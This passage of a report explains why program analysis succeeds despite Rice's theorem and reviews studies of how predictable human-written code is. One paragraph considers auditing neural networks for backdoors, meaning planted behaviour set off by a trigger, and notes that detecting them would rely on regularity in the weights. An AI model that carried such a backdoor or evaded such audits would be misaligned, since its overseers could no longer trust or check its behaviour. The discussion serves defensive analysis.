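# The statistical regularity of human-written code, and whether trained neural networks have anything like it

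## Why program analysis works on problems that theory calls undecidable

Program analysis uses one computer program to find facts about another. Compilers, which translate what a programmer writes into instructions for a machine, have long relied on it to produce faster code. Since about the end of the 1990s, its main uses have shifted towards finding bugs and security holes. This report mostly covers static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. Typical questions are whether a variable always has a value before the program first reads it, whether a pointer (a variable holding the address of something in memory) can be empty when the program follows it, and whether an addition can produce a number too large for the space reserved for it.

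By 2015 Coverity, IBM and several other companies offered tools that try to answer such questions for large programs, even though a theorem from the early 1950s implies that no algorithm can answer any of them correctly for all programs. One explanation of why the tools are still useful is that people write repetitive, predictable code, and the tools only have to handle code of that kind. If this explanation is right, it also matters for people who want to inspect trained neural networks. They too face questions that are hopeless in the worst case, and similar regularity in the networks could help them.

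### Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable when no algorithm, however long it runs, answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm solves it for all programs and inputs. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended the result to other properties of what programs compute. In modern wording, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

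Both conditions are needed. The property must depend only on what the program computes, so two programs that compute the same function must either both have it or both lack it. "Returns the square of its input" is such a property. "Contains an if-statement" is instead a property of the program's text, and a tool can check it by reading that text. The other condition, that some programs have the property and others lack it, excludes only questions whose answer is the same for every program.

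The proof supposes that a checker can report, always correctly, whether any given program computes squares. We could then use it to find out whether a program *a* halts on an input *i*. We write a new program *t* that accepts a number *n*, runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result, and returns *n*². If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* returns the square of every number it receives. If *a* runs forever, *t* never returns anything. So *t* computes squares exactly when *a* halts on *i*, and we can learn from the checker's answer for *t* whether *a* halts, without having to run *t*. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist. The same construction works for any other property that a never-halting program lacks. If a never-halting program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.

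Undecidability remains even when every program stops. Rice's paper shows that the result still holds when restricted to functions defined on every input, and even to the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those computed by programs whose every loop has a limit fixed before the loop begins. Georgia Tech's lecture notes *Static Program Analysis* give an example. A program sets *x* to 0, picks a random whole number *r*, simulates some machine *M* for *r* steps, and sets *x* to 1 if *M* has finished by then. Every run of this program ends. But *x* has the same final value on all runs only if *M* never halts, so a tool that could always tell whether a variable ends up constant would solve the halting problem. The difficulty is that *r* has infinitely many possible values, so no finite amount of testing can cover them all.

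Rice's theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program. It leaves open whether some method is right about a given program or class of programs. As Rice wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The programs people have written are a finite collection, and for any finite collection a correct table of answers exists, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. The theorem therefore sets no limit on how well a tool can do on these programs, though it also gives no reason to expect that a tool will do well.

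### Soundness, false positives and false negatives

Even on arbitrary programs, an analyser has some leeway because it need not always give a definite answer. Any automatic tool must fail on some programs. *Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot's overview of the theory he co-founded, lists the ways it can fail: it may run forever, miss errors, or raise alarms about errors that cannot happen.

In bug finding, a sound tool detects every error of a certain class, so it has no false negatives (missed errors). If it reports nothing, the program has no errors of that class. A complete tool has no false positives (warnings about things that are not errors). Rice's theorem implies that, for any interesting class of errors, no tool can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish on every program, but a tool can still have two of these three properties.

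Most sound analysers work by over-approximation. They compute a set that contains every state the program can reach but may also contain states it cannot reach, then check whether the set includes any bad states. If it does not, the program is safe. If it does, the analyser issues a warning, which may be false because the program may never reach the bad state.

An example from the Georgia Tech notes shows where the excess comes from. Suppose the tool tracks only the sign of each number and analyzes *x* + (−*x*) with *x* positive. It records *x* as positive and −*x* as negative. A positive number plus a negative one can have any sign, so the tool records the sum as "unknown", although it is always 0. If the program then adds 1 to the sum and divides by the result, the divisor is always 1, but the tool can't rule out zero and warns of a division by zero. Each step of the analysis is correct,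 but the tool has lost the connection between the two occurrences of *x*. A more detailed analysis that kept the connection would take more time and memory.

Researchers disagree about whether missed errors or false alarms are worse. Bertrand Meyer, a designer of programming languages, has argued in Communications of the ACM that missed errors do more damage, so soundness should have priority. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues weigh the harm from missed errors against computing time and the time users waste on spurious warnings, and expect the balance to differ between an aircraft and a text editor. In practice, most tools make such compromises. Benjamin Livshits and nine other researchers wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (Communications of the ACM, 2015) that every realistic whole-program tool they knew of deliberately made unsound choices.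 A typical analysis of JavaScript, for instance, may assume that *eval*, a command that runs a piece of text as code, does nothing. Its designers could treat *eval* soundly by assuming that it might do anything, but the results would be too vague to use.

This partly explains the clash between theory and practice. A tool that returned "don't know" for every program would be consistent with Rice's theorem, and it would be sound if "don't know" were read as a warning. We still need to explain why real tools return "don't know" rarely enough, and find enough real errors among their warnings, to be worth running.

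### The explanation from regularity

The usual explanation rests on an idea that Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) took from research on human language in *On the Naturalness of Software*. English permits an enormous variety of sentences, but people mostly say predictable things, and speech recognisers became useful once engineers built them on statistics of what people say instead of grammar from first principles. Hindle and colleagues proposed that programming languages are similarly flexible and powerful in theory, but that "the programs that real people actually write are mostly simple and rather repetitive". They also found that code is more predictable than English. In *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) concluded that tools could therefore aim to do well in most cases rather than in the worst case.

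From here one can build an explanation of why program analysis works. Its premises are these:

1. The programs that people write occupy a small and regular part of the space of possible programs.
2. Analysis tools exploit that regularity, whether or not their designers meant them to.
3. Tools therefore succeed on human-written code, even though the worst case over all programs is hopeless.

The argument is attractive but loose, because a class of programs can be small and extremely repetitive and still be as hard to analyze as the class of all programs. The program *t* in the proof above shows this. If *a* is a universal program, one that can simulate any program given to it as data, and only the input *i* varies, the resulting programs are identical except for one constant, yet no algorithm can decide which of them compute squares. A statistical model could predict their text almost perfectly.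 The argument therefore needs a regularity that bears on what programs do. Names, formatting and the order of methods help make code predictable to a reader, but as Allamanis and colleagues point out, they have no effect on what a program computes. They still expect a link between predictability and behavior, on the grounds that programmers prefer conventional code because its meaning is easier to see. This is plausible, but it is a claim about programmers' motives and doesn't show that conventional code is easier to analyze.

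Program analyses differ in whether and how they depend on the regularity of code. Some bug finders learn common patterns from a large collection of code and flag the exceptions, so they plainly depend on it. The sign analysis described above uses no statistics, and its guarantee holds for any program. The number of false alarms it raises could still depend on programmers' habits, and there is some evidence that this number varies with the kind of program. Cousot reports that industrial users have had analysers with very few or no false alarms, but for specific families of programs and properties. That falls well short of showing that human code in general is statistically regular and that this is why analysis works.

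A rival explanation is that analysis is helped by particular structures that programmers put into their code, which need not be the same thing as the code being predictable. Xie and colleagues observe that a small amount of extra information from the programmer, most familiarly the types of variables, can turn an undecidable problem into one that a tool solves in time proportional to the program's length. In *Limitations and Evolution*, iabervon (2006), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, argued that code is already defective if it takes substantial analysis to establish that it is safe, because the next person to edit it will probably break it. A checker of human code can therefore treat "too hard to tell" as a fault in the code, which makes Rice's theorem much less of an obstacle. The same commenter noted that this does not help someone who must accept any program that breaks no rules,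 since that person cannot reject code merely for being obscure.

### Neural networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a different sort of program. Each of its layers takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A ReLU unit with weights 2 and −3 outputs 5 for the inputs 4 and 1, because 8 − 3 = 5, and outputs 0 for the inputs 1 and 1, because 2 − 3 = −1. These outputs are the network's activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same. In symbols, a layer turns the list *a* into *f*(*Wa* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights, *b* is a list of constants (usually counted among the weights) and *f* is the fixed function. Large language models have billions of weights.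 Engineers write the short program that does this arithmetic, but training sets the weights through many small adjustments that reduce the network's error on examples. Reading the engineers' program therefore reveals almost nothing about what the network will do, because that depends on the weights.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed neural network with inputs of bounded size. As Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, such a network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops. If its input has *L* bits, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and one can in principle try them all and check each output. Any property of the outputs that one can check case by case is therefore decidable. In practice, there can be far too many inputs to try. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which makes about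 10^236 possible images, while Melo and colleagues suggest that an engineer might regard 2^80, or about 10^24, as within reach.

There are better methods than trying every input, but no known method is always fast. Großmann (2026) collects the results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that all known methods take exponentially long on the hardest cases. For one class of transformers, the type of network behind language models, the same task is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann notes that these worst-case results do not make every restricted case hard. Rice's theorem likewise does not rule out analyzing particular programs.

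Undecidability returns when some part of the problem is unbounded. Melo and colleagues give the example of an agent, a language model that runs in a loop and acts on its own earlier output, with no limit on the number of rounds. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) derives a result in the style of Rice's theorem for working out what a neural circuit does, and its proof requires the circuit's definition to include an infinite set. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) finds that checking an AI system within one fixed finite environment is decidable but takes a great deal of computation, while checking it across all finite environments at once is undecidable.

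Neural networks and ordinary software differ less in decidability than it seems. A real computer has finite memory, so a program running on it has finitely many states, and strictly speaking its behaviour is decidable too. But *M* bits of memory allow 2^*M* states, which is too many to enumerate. In both cases the practical obstacle is the amount of computation required, and the worst-case theorems don't rule out tools that do well on the examples that occur in practice, provided those examples have some helpful structure.

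Program analysis is thought to work on real code because people write code in regular ways. Training may or may not give networks a comparable regularity. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a network contains a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. To work as a bug finder does, the auditor would need the weights to follow common patterns, across networks or across parts of one network, and backdoors to depart from those patterns. Weights are not written for a reader, so the usual reason for expecting such patterns in code does not apply, though there may be others. The auditor also cannot use iabervon's rule and reject whatever is too hard to understand, because at present that would mean rejecting nearly every large network.

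## How predictable human-written code is

The explanation from regularity starts with the claim that people write repetitive and predictable code. Researchers have tested this by counting how much of a program already exists, fragment by fragment, in other programs. They have also trained statistical models on some code and measured how well the models predict the rest. The main studies with simple statistical models date from the first half of the 2010s. Later work repeated the prediction experiments with neural networks.

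### How long a fragment must be before it is unique

Both methods treat source code as a sequence of tokens, the smallest units of a programming language. For instance, the line `if ((path[dlen] == '/'))` has eleven tokens: the keyword `if`, two names, the operator `==`, the character `'/'`, and six brackets.

*A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (Gabel and Su, 2010) asked how much of a software project a programmer could assemble by copying and pasting existing code. Gabel and Su approximated "existing code" with about 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java, some 420 million lines, most of them from the Fedora distribution of Linux. They took every run of *g* consecutive tokens in a project and searched for it in the rest of the collection. A token counts as redundant if it belongs to at least one run found elsewhere. Suppose *g* is 8 and another project contains `while (path[dlen]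 == '/') ++dlen;`. This code shares the eight-token run `(path[dlen] == '/')` with the line above, so eight of the eleven tokens in the line above are redundant.

Two code fragments can do the same thing and differ only in the names the programmers chose. Gabel and Su therefore took each measurement twice, once on the code as written and once after replacing the names in each fragment with neutral labels, so that `path[dlen]` and `line[pos]` would match. The median project had the following percentages of redundant tokens.

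| Fragment length (tokens) | C, as written | C, names replaced | C++, as written | C++, names replaced | Java, as written | Java, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63.3 | 98.3 | 54.5 | 97.9 | 69.5 | 98.2 |
| 20 | 7.8 | 59.5 | 3.2 | 48.1 | 9.6 | 72.2 |
| 35 | 4.1 | 14.8 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 23.0 |
| 77 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 120 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

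More than half of the six-token sequences in a typical project, each about one line of code, appear word for word elsewhere, and nearly all do when names are ignored. At 20 tokens, roughly three lines, exact matches are rare, but about half to three quarters of the code still matches when names are ignored. Allowing one more token to differ raises the Java figure from 72% to 88%. At 77 tokens, almost all code is unique. Gabel and Su conclude that code repeats itself at lengths of about one to seven lines.

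To reduce the effect of deliberate copying on these numbers, the study ignored the standard lines at the top of a file that load libraries, and did not count matches between files with the same content or the same name. The two sets of figures also help to separate copying from coincidence. They nearly agree for long matches, which are mostly copies, but are far apart at 20 tokens. This suggests that many programmers arrive at the same short forms independently and fill in their own names.

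The collection might still have been too small to contain every common fragment. To check, Gabel and Su measured the redundancy of one Java game against samples of the collection, doubling the sample each time from about 1,000 files to 600,000. Redundancy rose quickly, then levelled off before the sample reached half the full size. They checked only one project this way, and all the code was open source, so the result may not hold for commercial software, though they doubted that it would differ much.

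### From counts to bits

Gabel and Su's measure records only whether a fragment occurs elsewhere, either exactly or with at most a fixed number of tokens different. A fragment that occurs once counts the same as one that occurs a million times. A language model gives a finer measure because it assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens. The probability of a sequence *a*₁ *a*₂ … *a*ₙ is the probability of *a*₁, times the probability of *a*₂ given *a*₁, times the probability of *a*₃ given *a*₁ and *a*₂, and so on.

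Nobody can estimate these probabilities for long histories, since almost every long history occurs only once. The n-gram model avoids the problem by assuming that only the last few tokens matter. In a trigram model (*n* = 3), each token depends on the two before it, and its probability is a ratio of two counts from the training code:

*p*(*c* | *a b*) = count(*a b c*) / count(*a b*)

Consider the fragment `i < n ; i ++`, from the head of a typical loop. Take the first two tokens as given. With invented but plausible counts, the trigram model scores the other four like this:

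| Two tokens before | Times seen | Next token | Times it followed | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i <` | 800 | `n` | 200 | 1/4 | 2 |
| `< n` | 400 | `;` | 200 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `n ;` | 1,600 | `i` | 200 | 1/8 | 3 |
| `; i` | 1,600 | `++` | 800 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last column is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, which measures how surprising the token is. A certain token costs 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Cross-entropy is the average cost per token:

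cross-entropy = −(1/*n*) × [log₂ *p*(*a*₁) + log₂ *p*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + … + log₂ *p*(*a*ₙ | *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁)]

Here the average is (2 + 1 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.75 bits per token. A model that treated all 1,024 tokens in the language as equally likely would need 10 bits per token.

Test code often contains sequences that the training code lacks. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10^12 possible trigrams, far more than the training code can cover, so many ordinary ones have a count of zero. If a test file contains even one of these, the formula gives that trigram probability zero. Its negative log probability is then infinite, and so is the file's average. Smoothing fixes this by moving some probability from sequences that occurred in the training code to sequences that did not.

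The simplest kind of smoothing adds 1 to every count. In the example, `n` would then follow `i <` with probability (200 + 1)/(800 + 10,000), or about 0.019, and would take 5.7 bits instead of 2. A token never seen in that position would take 13.4. These estimates are poor for a context that occurred 800 times, because the 10,000 added ones far outnumber the real counts. Hindle and colleagues found that this kind of smoothing exaggerates surprises in code. They used modified Kneser-Ney smoothing, which subtracts a small amount from each count and redistributes the freed probability using estimates from shorter contexts.

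### Java, C and English compared

In 2012, Hindle and colleagues used these tools to compare three bodies of text. The first was ten Java projects of between about 60,000 and 1.5 million lines. The second was the source of 593 packages from the Ubuntu distribution of Linux, mostly in C and sorted into ten categories such as mail, graphics and web. The third was English, from the Brown corpus and a selection of Project Gutenberg books. Hindle and colleagues removed the comments from the code, trained a model on 90% of the lines of each corpus, measured its cross-entropy on the remaining 10%, and averaged over ten such splits.

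Encoding English took about 10 bits per token when the model ignored context, and just under 8 when it used sequences of ten tokens. Java came down to between 3 and 4 bits, and in some cases to less than 2. In both languages, most of the improvement came from using sequences of up to three or four tokens. If all the tokens in each Java project had been equally likely, encoding would have taken 13 to 17 bits per token. A difference of four bits between Java and English means that the model gave the actual next token a probability 16 times higher in Java, on a geometric average.

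The comparison somewhat overstates how much more predictable Java is than English. A Java token is often a bracket or a semicolon, which is easy to predict, while an English token is usually a word. The English collections also mix many authors and subjects, whereas each Java model learned from one project and then predicted other code from the same project.

Hindle and colleagues raised a related worry, that the model might have learned only Java's small, rigid grammar. They reasoned that, if so, a model trained on one Java project should predict other Java projects as well as its own. So they trained a trigram model on each of the ten projects and tested it on the other nine. Every project, even the smallest, was more predictable from its own code than from any other project's. The models had therefore learned more than Java's grammar. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the predictability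 comes from syntax, a question that *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* takes up.

The same result shows that much of the low cross-entropy depends on the vocabulary and habits of a single project, so a tool trained only on other projects' code would miss a good part of the regularity. Similarity between programs helps somewhat. In the Ubuntu code, models predicted packages from their own category better than packages from other categories, and the web category was especially regular. Allamanis and Sutton (2013), in *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, trained n-gram models on a far larger sample of 14,807 Java projects with over 350 million lines.

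### What prediction adds to the rules of the language

Low cross-entropy would be of little use if it only reflected what existing tools already worked out from the language's rules. Hindle and colleagues tested this with Eclipse, a widely used program for writing Java. Eclipse suggests what to type next based on what the language permits at that point, such as variables that exist and have the right type. They added a trigram model of the project, which ranked the tokens that usually come next.

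Eclipse did better on long names and the trigram model on short ones, so the merged tool showed Eclipse's list if Eclipse's top suggestions included anything longer than six characters, and half from each list otherwise. The test set was 40 files from each of five Java projects. The trigram model was trained on the remaining files, and the tools then had to predict every token of the 200 test files.

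For tokens of up to six characters, the merged list was right 33% to 67% more often than Eclipse alone. For tokens of 7 to 15 characters the gain was 3% to 16%. In keystrokes saved, the results were:

| Suggestions shown | Eclipse alone | Merged | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42,743 | 68,798 | 61% |
| 6 | 77,245 | 103,100 | 33% |
| 10 | 95,318 | 120,750 | 27% |

About half of the trigram model's successful suggestions were names specific to the project, not Java keywords. So knowing what programmers usually write helped a good deal beyond knowing what the language allows. However, the experiment was automated, with no programmer using the tool. A suggestion saves keystrokes only if someone notices and accepts it, and reading the list takes time.

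The part of the paper most relevant to why program analysis works is a conjecture near the end. Hindle and colleagues proposed that a program's deeper properties, which take analysers a lot of computation to find, usually show up on its surface in ways that are easy to detect. For example, a call to the C function `strcat`, which appends one piece of text to another without checking that there is room, is evidence of a possible overflow, though not proof. In another example, a method calls `open`, then `access` inside a loop, then `close`. This order suggests a rule that programmers should follow when using the three calls, and a tool could learn such rules from a large body of code so researchers wouldn't have to write them by hand.

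The authors called this "a leap of faith" and said that their support for it was anecdotal. The argument from regularity still needs evidence for this step, and the completion experiment does not provide it, because a tool can predict the next token without modeling what the program does.

### Repetition within a single file

An n-gram model trained on a large corpus learns what is common everywhere, but code also repeats itself locally. A programmer who invents the name `frameWidth` may use it fifteen times in the next hundred lines and never again. Zhaopeng Tu, Zhendong Su and Premkumar Devanbu called this property localness, and built a model that adds a small cache to the n-gram model. The cache holds the sequences found in the code near the point of prediction, and the model mixes its estimate with the one from the corpus. As Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) set it out in *On the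 "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, the formula is:

*P*(next token) = λ × *P*(from the corpus) + (1 − λ) × *P*(from the cache), where λ = γ / (γ + *H*)

*H* is the number of times the preceding tokens occur in the cache, and γ is a constant. If they never occur there, *H* is 0, λ is 1, and the model relies entirely on the corpus. The more often they occur, the more weight the cache receives.

If γ = 1 and the tokens `frame .` have appeared three times in the current file, each time followed by `width`, then λ is 1/4. If the corpus gives `width` a probability of 1/1000, the mixture gives it 1/4 × 1/1000 + 3/4 × 1, or about 0.75. The token's surprisal falls from about 10 bits to 0.4 bits.

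The cache considerably improved both cross-entropy and the accuracy of suggestions. Using only the tokens, the improved model was about as accurate as a leading model of the time that also used information about the code's meaning. A programmer's local habits therefore carry information that is lost when averaging over a large corpus. Code that looks odd compared with a large corpus may be normal for its own file, and a tool that ignored the file would flag it as unusual.

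Code also has layers, with methods inside classes, classes inside packages and packages inside projects, and names tend to repeat within the layer that defines them. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017) therefore argued for nested models, in which the patterns of an outer layer are available to everything inside it. They added that an interactive tool would have to update such a model quickly as the programmer moved between parts of a project.

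### Neural networks and large language models

In the long run, a model's cross-entropy on a body of code cannot fall below the code's true unpredictability, but it can be well above it if the model misses patterns. The n-gram results are therefore upper limits on that unpredictability. A trigram model looks back only two tokens, so a model that uses more context should find more patterns.

Early neural language models had trouble with names because they chose each token from a fixed list, while programmers can invent any name they like. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) had the network read and write names in pieces, so that it could handle `getUserName` as `get`, `User` and `Name` even if the full name never appeared in its training data. That network predicted Java, C and Python better than the n-gram models did. On Java, a network of the same kind reached 3.15 bits per token on unfamiliar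 projects, and 1.04 bits when it could learn from other code in the same project. The figure for unfamiliar projects is within the range that the n-gram model of Hindle and colleagues reached only when trained on code from the same project, though the comparison is rough because the test code differed.

Large language models are trained on far more text than earlier models and can read much more of the surrounding code before each prediction. *Black-box context-aware code completion* (van Dam, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether they still benefit from a cache of local patterns. It combined a large language model with an n-gram model trained on the whole current project and measured how often the pair completed code correctly. The gains were small and came mainly from names, which depend most on the project. The large model picked up local habits better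 from the current file alone than the n-gram model did from the entire project. Large models therefore capture most of the localness of code without a separate cache.

The broadest recent measurement is in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025). They ran 18 openly available language models, some released as recently as 2026, on 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects, with 161 files in each of 14 languages. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits. The loop fragment above, at 1.75 bits, has a perplexity of about 3.4, so predicting each token is on average as hard as choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens.

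Perplexities from different models are not directly comparable, partly because each model divides text into tokens differently. Kotti and colleagues therefore ranked the languages within each model and compared the rankings. This makes their results reliable on which languages are more predictable than others, but the rankings don't provide an up-to-date equivalent of the 2012 figure of 3 to 4 bits.

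Java, Go, C# and PHP were the most predictable languages, and Shell, Perl, R, Ruby and C the least. Shell, the language of system commands, was the least predictable for all 18 models, and Java was always among the three most predictable. Most models agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.95 between two models' results. The order was similar on files from an earlier study that shared nine of these languages (a rank correlation of 0.75). Java, Go, C# and PHP again took the first four places, and C and Ruby the last two. Comments made files slightly harder to predict, by less than 1% in the median file for every model, which is consistent with the older finding that English is less predictable than code.

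A low perplexity can also mean that the model was trained on the file. To reduce this risk, Kotti and colleagues used only projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source. The training data for the first LLaMA model and StarCoder 2 excluded such code, but outsiders cannot check this for most of the other models. Some languages may also look predictable because models were trained on more code in them. Kotti and colleagues found no significant relation between a language's share of LLaMA's training projects and its perplexity. JavaScript had the largest share but ranked near the middle in perplexity. With only 14 languages, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the correlation was in the expected direction.

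Kotti and colleagues also sorted the languages into "strongly typed" ones, in which the programmer usually declares what kind of data each variable holds, and scripting languages. In 43 of the 48 possible pairings of a strongly typed language with a scripting language, the strongly typed one was more predictable. The sorting is debatable, since it puts CSS, which describes the appearance of web pages, among the strongly typed languages and HTML among the scripting ones. Newer languages were also more predictable than older ones, and 14 languages are too few to separate the effect of age from that of types. The researchers suggest that declared types and fixed interfaces leave fewer legal ways to continue a line, but they ran no controlled experiment to test this. If they are right, Java code is predictable partly because of the language's design, regardless of who writes it.

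## Why human-written code repeats itself

Grammar also makes code predictable. In Java, an opening bracket always follows the word `while`, and a semicolon ends most statements. If rules like these produced all the repetition, the low cross-entropy of code would mostly reflect the programming language rather than the programmers. It would also do little to explain why program analysis works, since even Java programs that are hopeless to analyze obey Java's grammar. Researchers have therefore tried to separate the repetition that grammar requires from the repetition programmers choose, and to find out why they choose it.

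### Brackets, keywords and grammar

Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, studied 134 open-source projects in seven languages and argued that much of the measured predictability is trivial. Rahman's master's thesis, *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code and its Application* (2018), contains an earlier version of the study and a count of the tokens that belong to the language itself. In Java, these made up 59% of all tokens (44% separators such as brackets and semicolons, 9% keywords and 6% operators). The share ranged from 41% in Ruby to 61% in C#. Many of the correct guesses made by a tool that suggests the next token will therefore be punctuation.

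When Rahman and colleagues removed the syntax tokens, the cross-entropy of Java rose by 90% for three-token sequences and by about 100% for ten-token ones. In Scala, the rise for ten-token sequences was only 11%. They concluded that code without its syntax tokens is only slightly more repetitive than English.

Part of the rise comes from averaging. Suppose six tokens in ten are punctuation and keywords that take 1 bit each to encode, and the other four are names that take 6 bits each. The average is 3 bits. Removing the punctuation and keywords raises it to 6, although no name has become harder to predict. A fair comparison with English has to remove its equivalent words too, such as "the" and "of", which are easy to guess.

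Rahman and colleagues did remove such words, but they compared the same stripped English with both full Java and stripped Java. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) objected to this fixed baseline in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, and Rahman's figures support the objection. For three-token sequences, the stripped English took 2.7 times as many bits as full Java and 1.4 times as many as stripped Java. Stripping Java raised its bit count by 90%, which accounts for the whole change, since 2.7 divided by 1.9 is about 1.4.

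In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu removed function words and punctuation from English, and the corresponding keywords, operators and separators from code. The remaining code was mainly names, types and literal values such as numbers. With a trigram model, the median gap between English and the more predictable Java grew from about 3 bits per token to about 5.5. C, Clojure, Ruby and Haskell also remained at least 4 bits more predictable than English. The result is not specific to English, because German and Spanish were within 1 bit of English before any words were removed, while all five programming languages were at least 2 bits more predictable.

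Both groups therefore found that stripped code is still more predictable than stripped English, but they disagree about how much. The sizes of the gap are hard to reconcile because Rahman compared averages, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu compared medians, and they used different English texts. The choice of English text matters a good deal. Against posts from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, Rahman found that English took only 1.1 to 1.2 times as many bits as stripped Java for sequences of two or more tokens.

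Removing words doesn't fully remove grammar, because grammar also limits the order of the words that remain. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu therefore supplied the grammar to the model instead. A parse tree shows how the parts of a sentence or program fit together. "They saw the building with a telescope" has two parse trees, one in which they look through the telescope and one in which the building has it. The researchers wrote the parse trees of English sentences and Java files as sequences, trained neural networks on them, and counted only the surprise at the words and tokens themselves. In the larger network, the gap between English and Java fell from about 3.4 bits to about 0.7.

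The test shows that grammar matters a lot, but it doesn't give grammar's exact share of the gap. Some of the 2.7 bits that disappeared, about four fifths of the gap, may reflect habit, because a parse tree also records decisions that the grammar left open, such as the programmer's choice of a `for` loop. Some of the remaining 0.7 bits is still due to grammar, since about 23% of Java tokens, mostly brackets and dots, followed from the tree with certainty, compared with 5% of English tokens. Grammar doesn't account for the whole gap, as Hindle and colleagues' cross-project test also indicates, since the Java projects that predicted one another poorly all had the same grammar.

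### Writing that takes effort

Programmers might repeat themselves because code is hard to write and read, and because misreading it can have serious consequences. A familiar phrase is quicker to write and less likely to mislead. This motive is hard to test directly, so Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu looked for its effects in English. If effort and the consequences of misunderstanding make people repetitive, then legal and technical writing, instructions, and essays in a foreign language should all resemble code more than ordinary prose does.

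They compared each kind of text with the Brown corpus, a balanced collection of general English, and with a small sample of Java. A trigram model gave these median differences, in bits per token.

| Text | Below general English | Above Java |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking recipes | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| United States legal code | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| NASA directives | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Learners' essays on 20 questions, mostly by Koreans | 1.7 | 1.5 |
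| Chinese learners' essays on about 1,000 topics | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Shakespeare | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Science fiction novels | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Developers' commit messages | 0.1 | 3.3 |

The law, the recipes and the directives are nearly as predictable as Java on this measure, and the learners' essays are about halfway between Java and general English. A neural model that could use longer contexts widened the gap between Java and the rest, but the law and the recipes were still only about 1.1 bits above Java.

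A narrow subject makes any text more predictable, and most of these collections are narrow, which could explain why they are repetitive. Two comparisons partly test this explanation. Shakespeare's works have one author and the novels one genre, yet both are close to general English in predictability. The learners' essays on about 1,000 topics are nearly as repetitive as those on 20. Neither comparison covers the law or the recipes, whose subjects may be narrower than those of any novel.

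Commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to each change, fit the theory less well. They are technical, yet they were hardly more predictable than general English. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu suggest that developers may not take much care over them, and cite earlier complaints about poor software documentation. That explanation is after the fact, but the result does count against a different theory, that code is repetitive because programmers are repetitive people, since their notes should then be repetitive too.

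### Two audiences for the same text

The naturalness hypothesis of Allamanis, Barr, Devanbu and Sutton centres on the effort of reading code. They propose that software is a form of human communication, and that large bodies of code therefore have statistical properties like those of human language, which engineers can use to build better tools.

On the dual-channel account, code also communicates with two audiences. A machine executes it, and its meaning on that channel is exact. Other programmers read it to repair or extend it, and they have to work out its meaning with limited time and attention. In an example from Casalnuovo and colleagues, `i = i + 1` and `i = 1 + i` both add one to a counter. The choice makes no difference to a machine, but most programmers would strongly prefer the first. If readers could work out the meaning of any code as quickly and reliably as a machine, writers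 could choose freely among equivalent forms. Because readers can't, writers do better to choose the form that others will recognise at once.

Studies of how programmers read code offer some support. Experienced programmers often guess what a piece of code is for and then look for familiar signs that confirm the guess, instead of working out its meaning line by line. Casalnuovo and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which this kind of reading produced less brain activation than building up the meaning from the details.

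The account also suggests why code should be more repetitive than English, even though English is written for readers too. Two English phrases rarely mean exactly the same thing. For example, someone who writes "butter and bread" instead of "bread and butter" may be hinting that there was a lot of butter. It is hard to think of a situation in which `1 + i` would convey anything that `i + 1` does not, so programmers have no reason to depart from the usual form. Casalnuovo and colleagues offer this as a theory for later work to test.

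### Do people prefer predictable code?

The comparisons between corpora don't show whether programmers prefer conventional code, as Allamanis and colleagues claim. Programs may also resemble each other because they have to do the same job. To rule this out, Casalnuovo and colleagues rewrote code without changing its meaning and tested whether the original was more predictable than the rewritten version.

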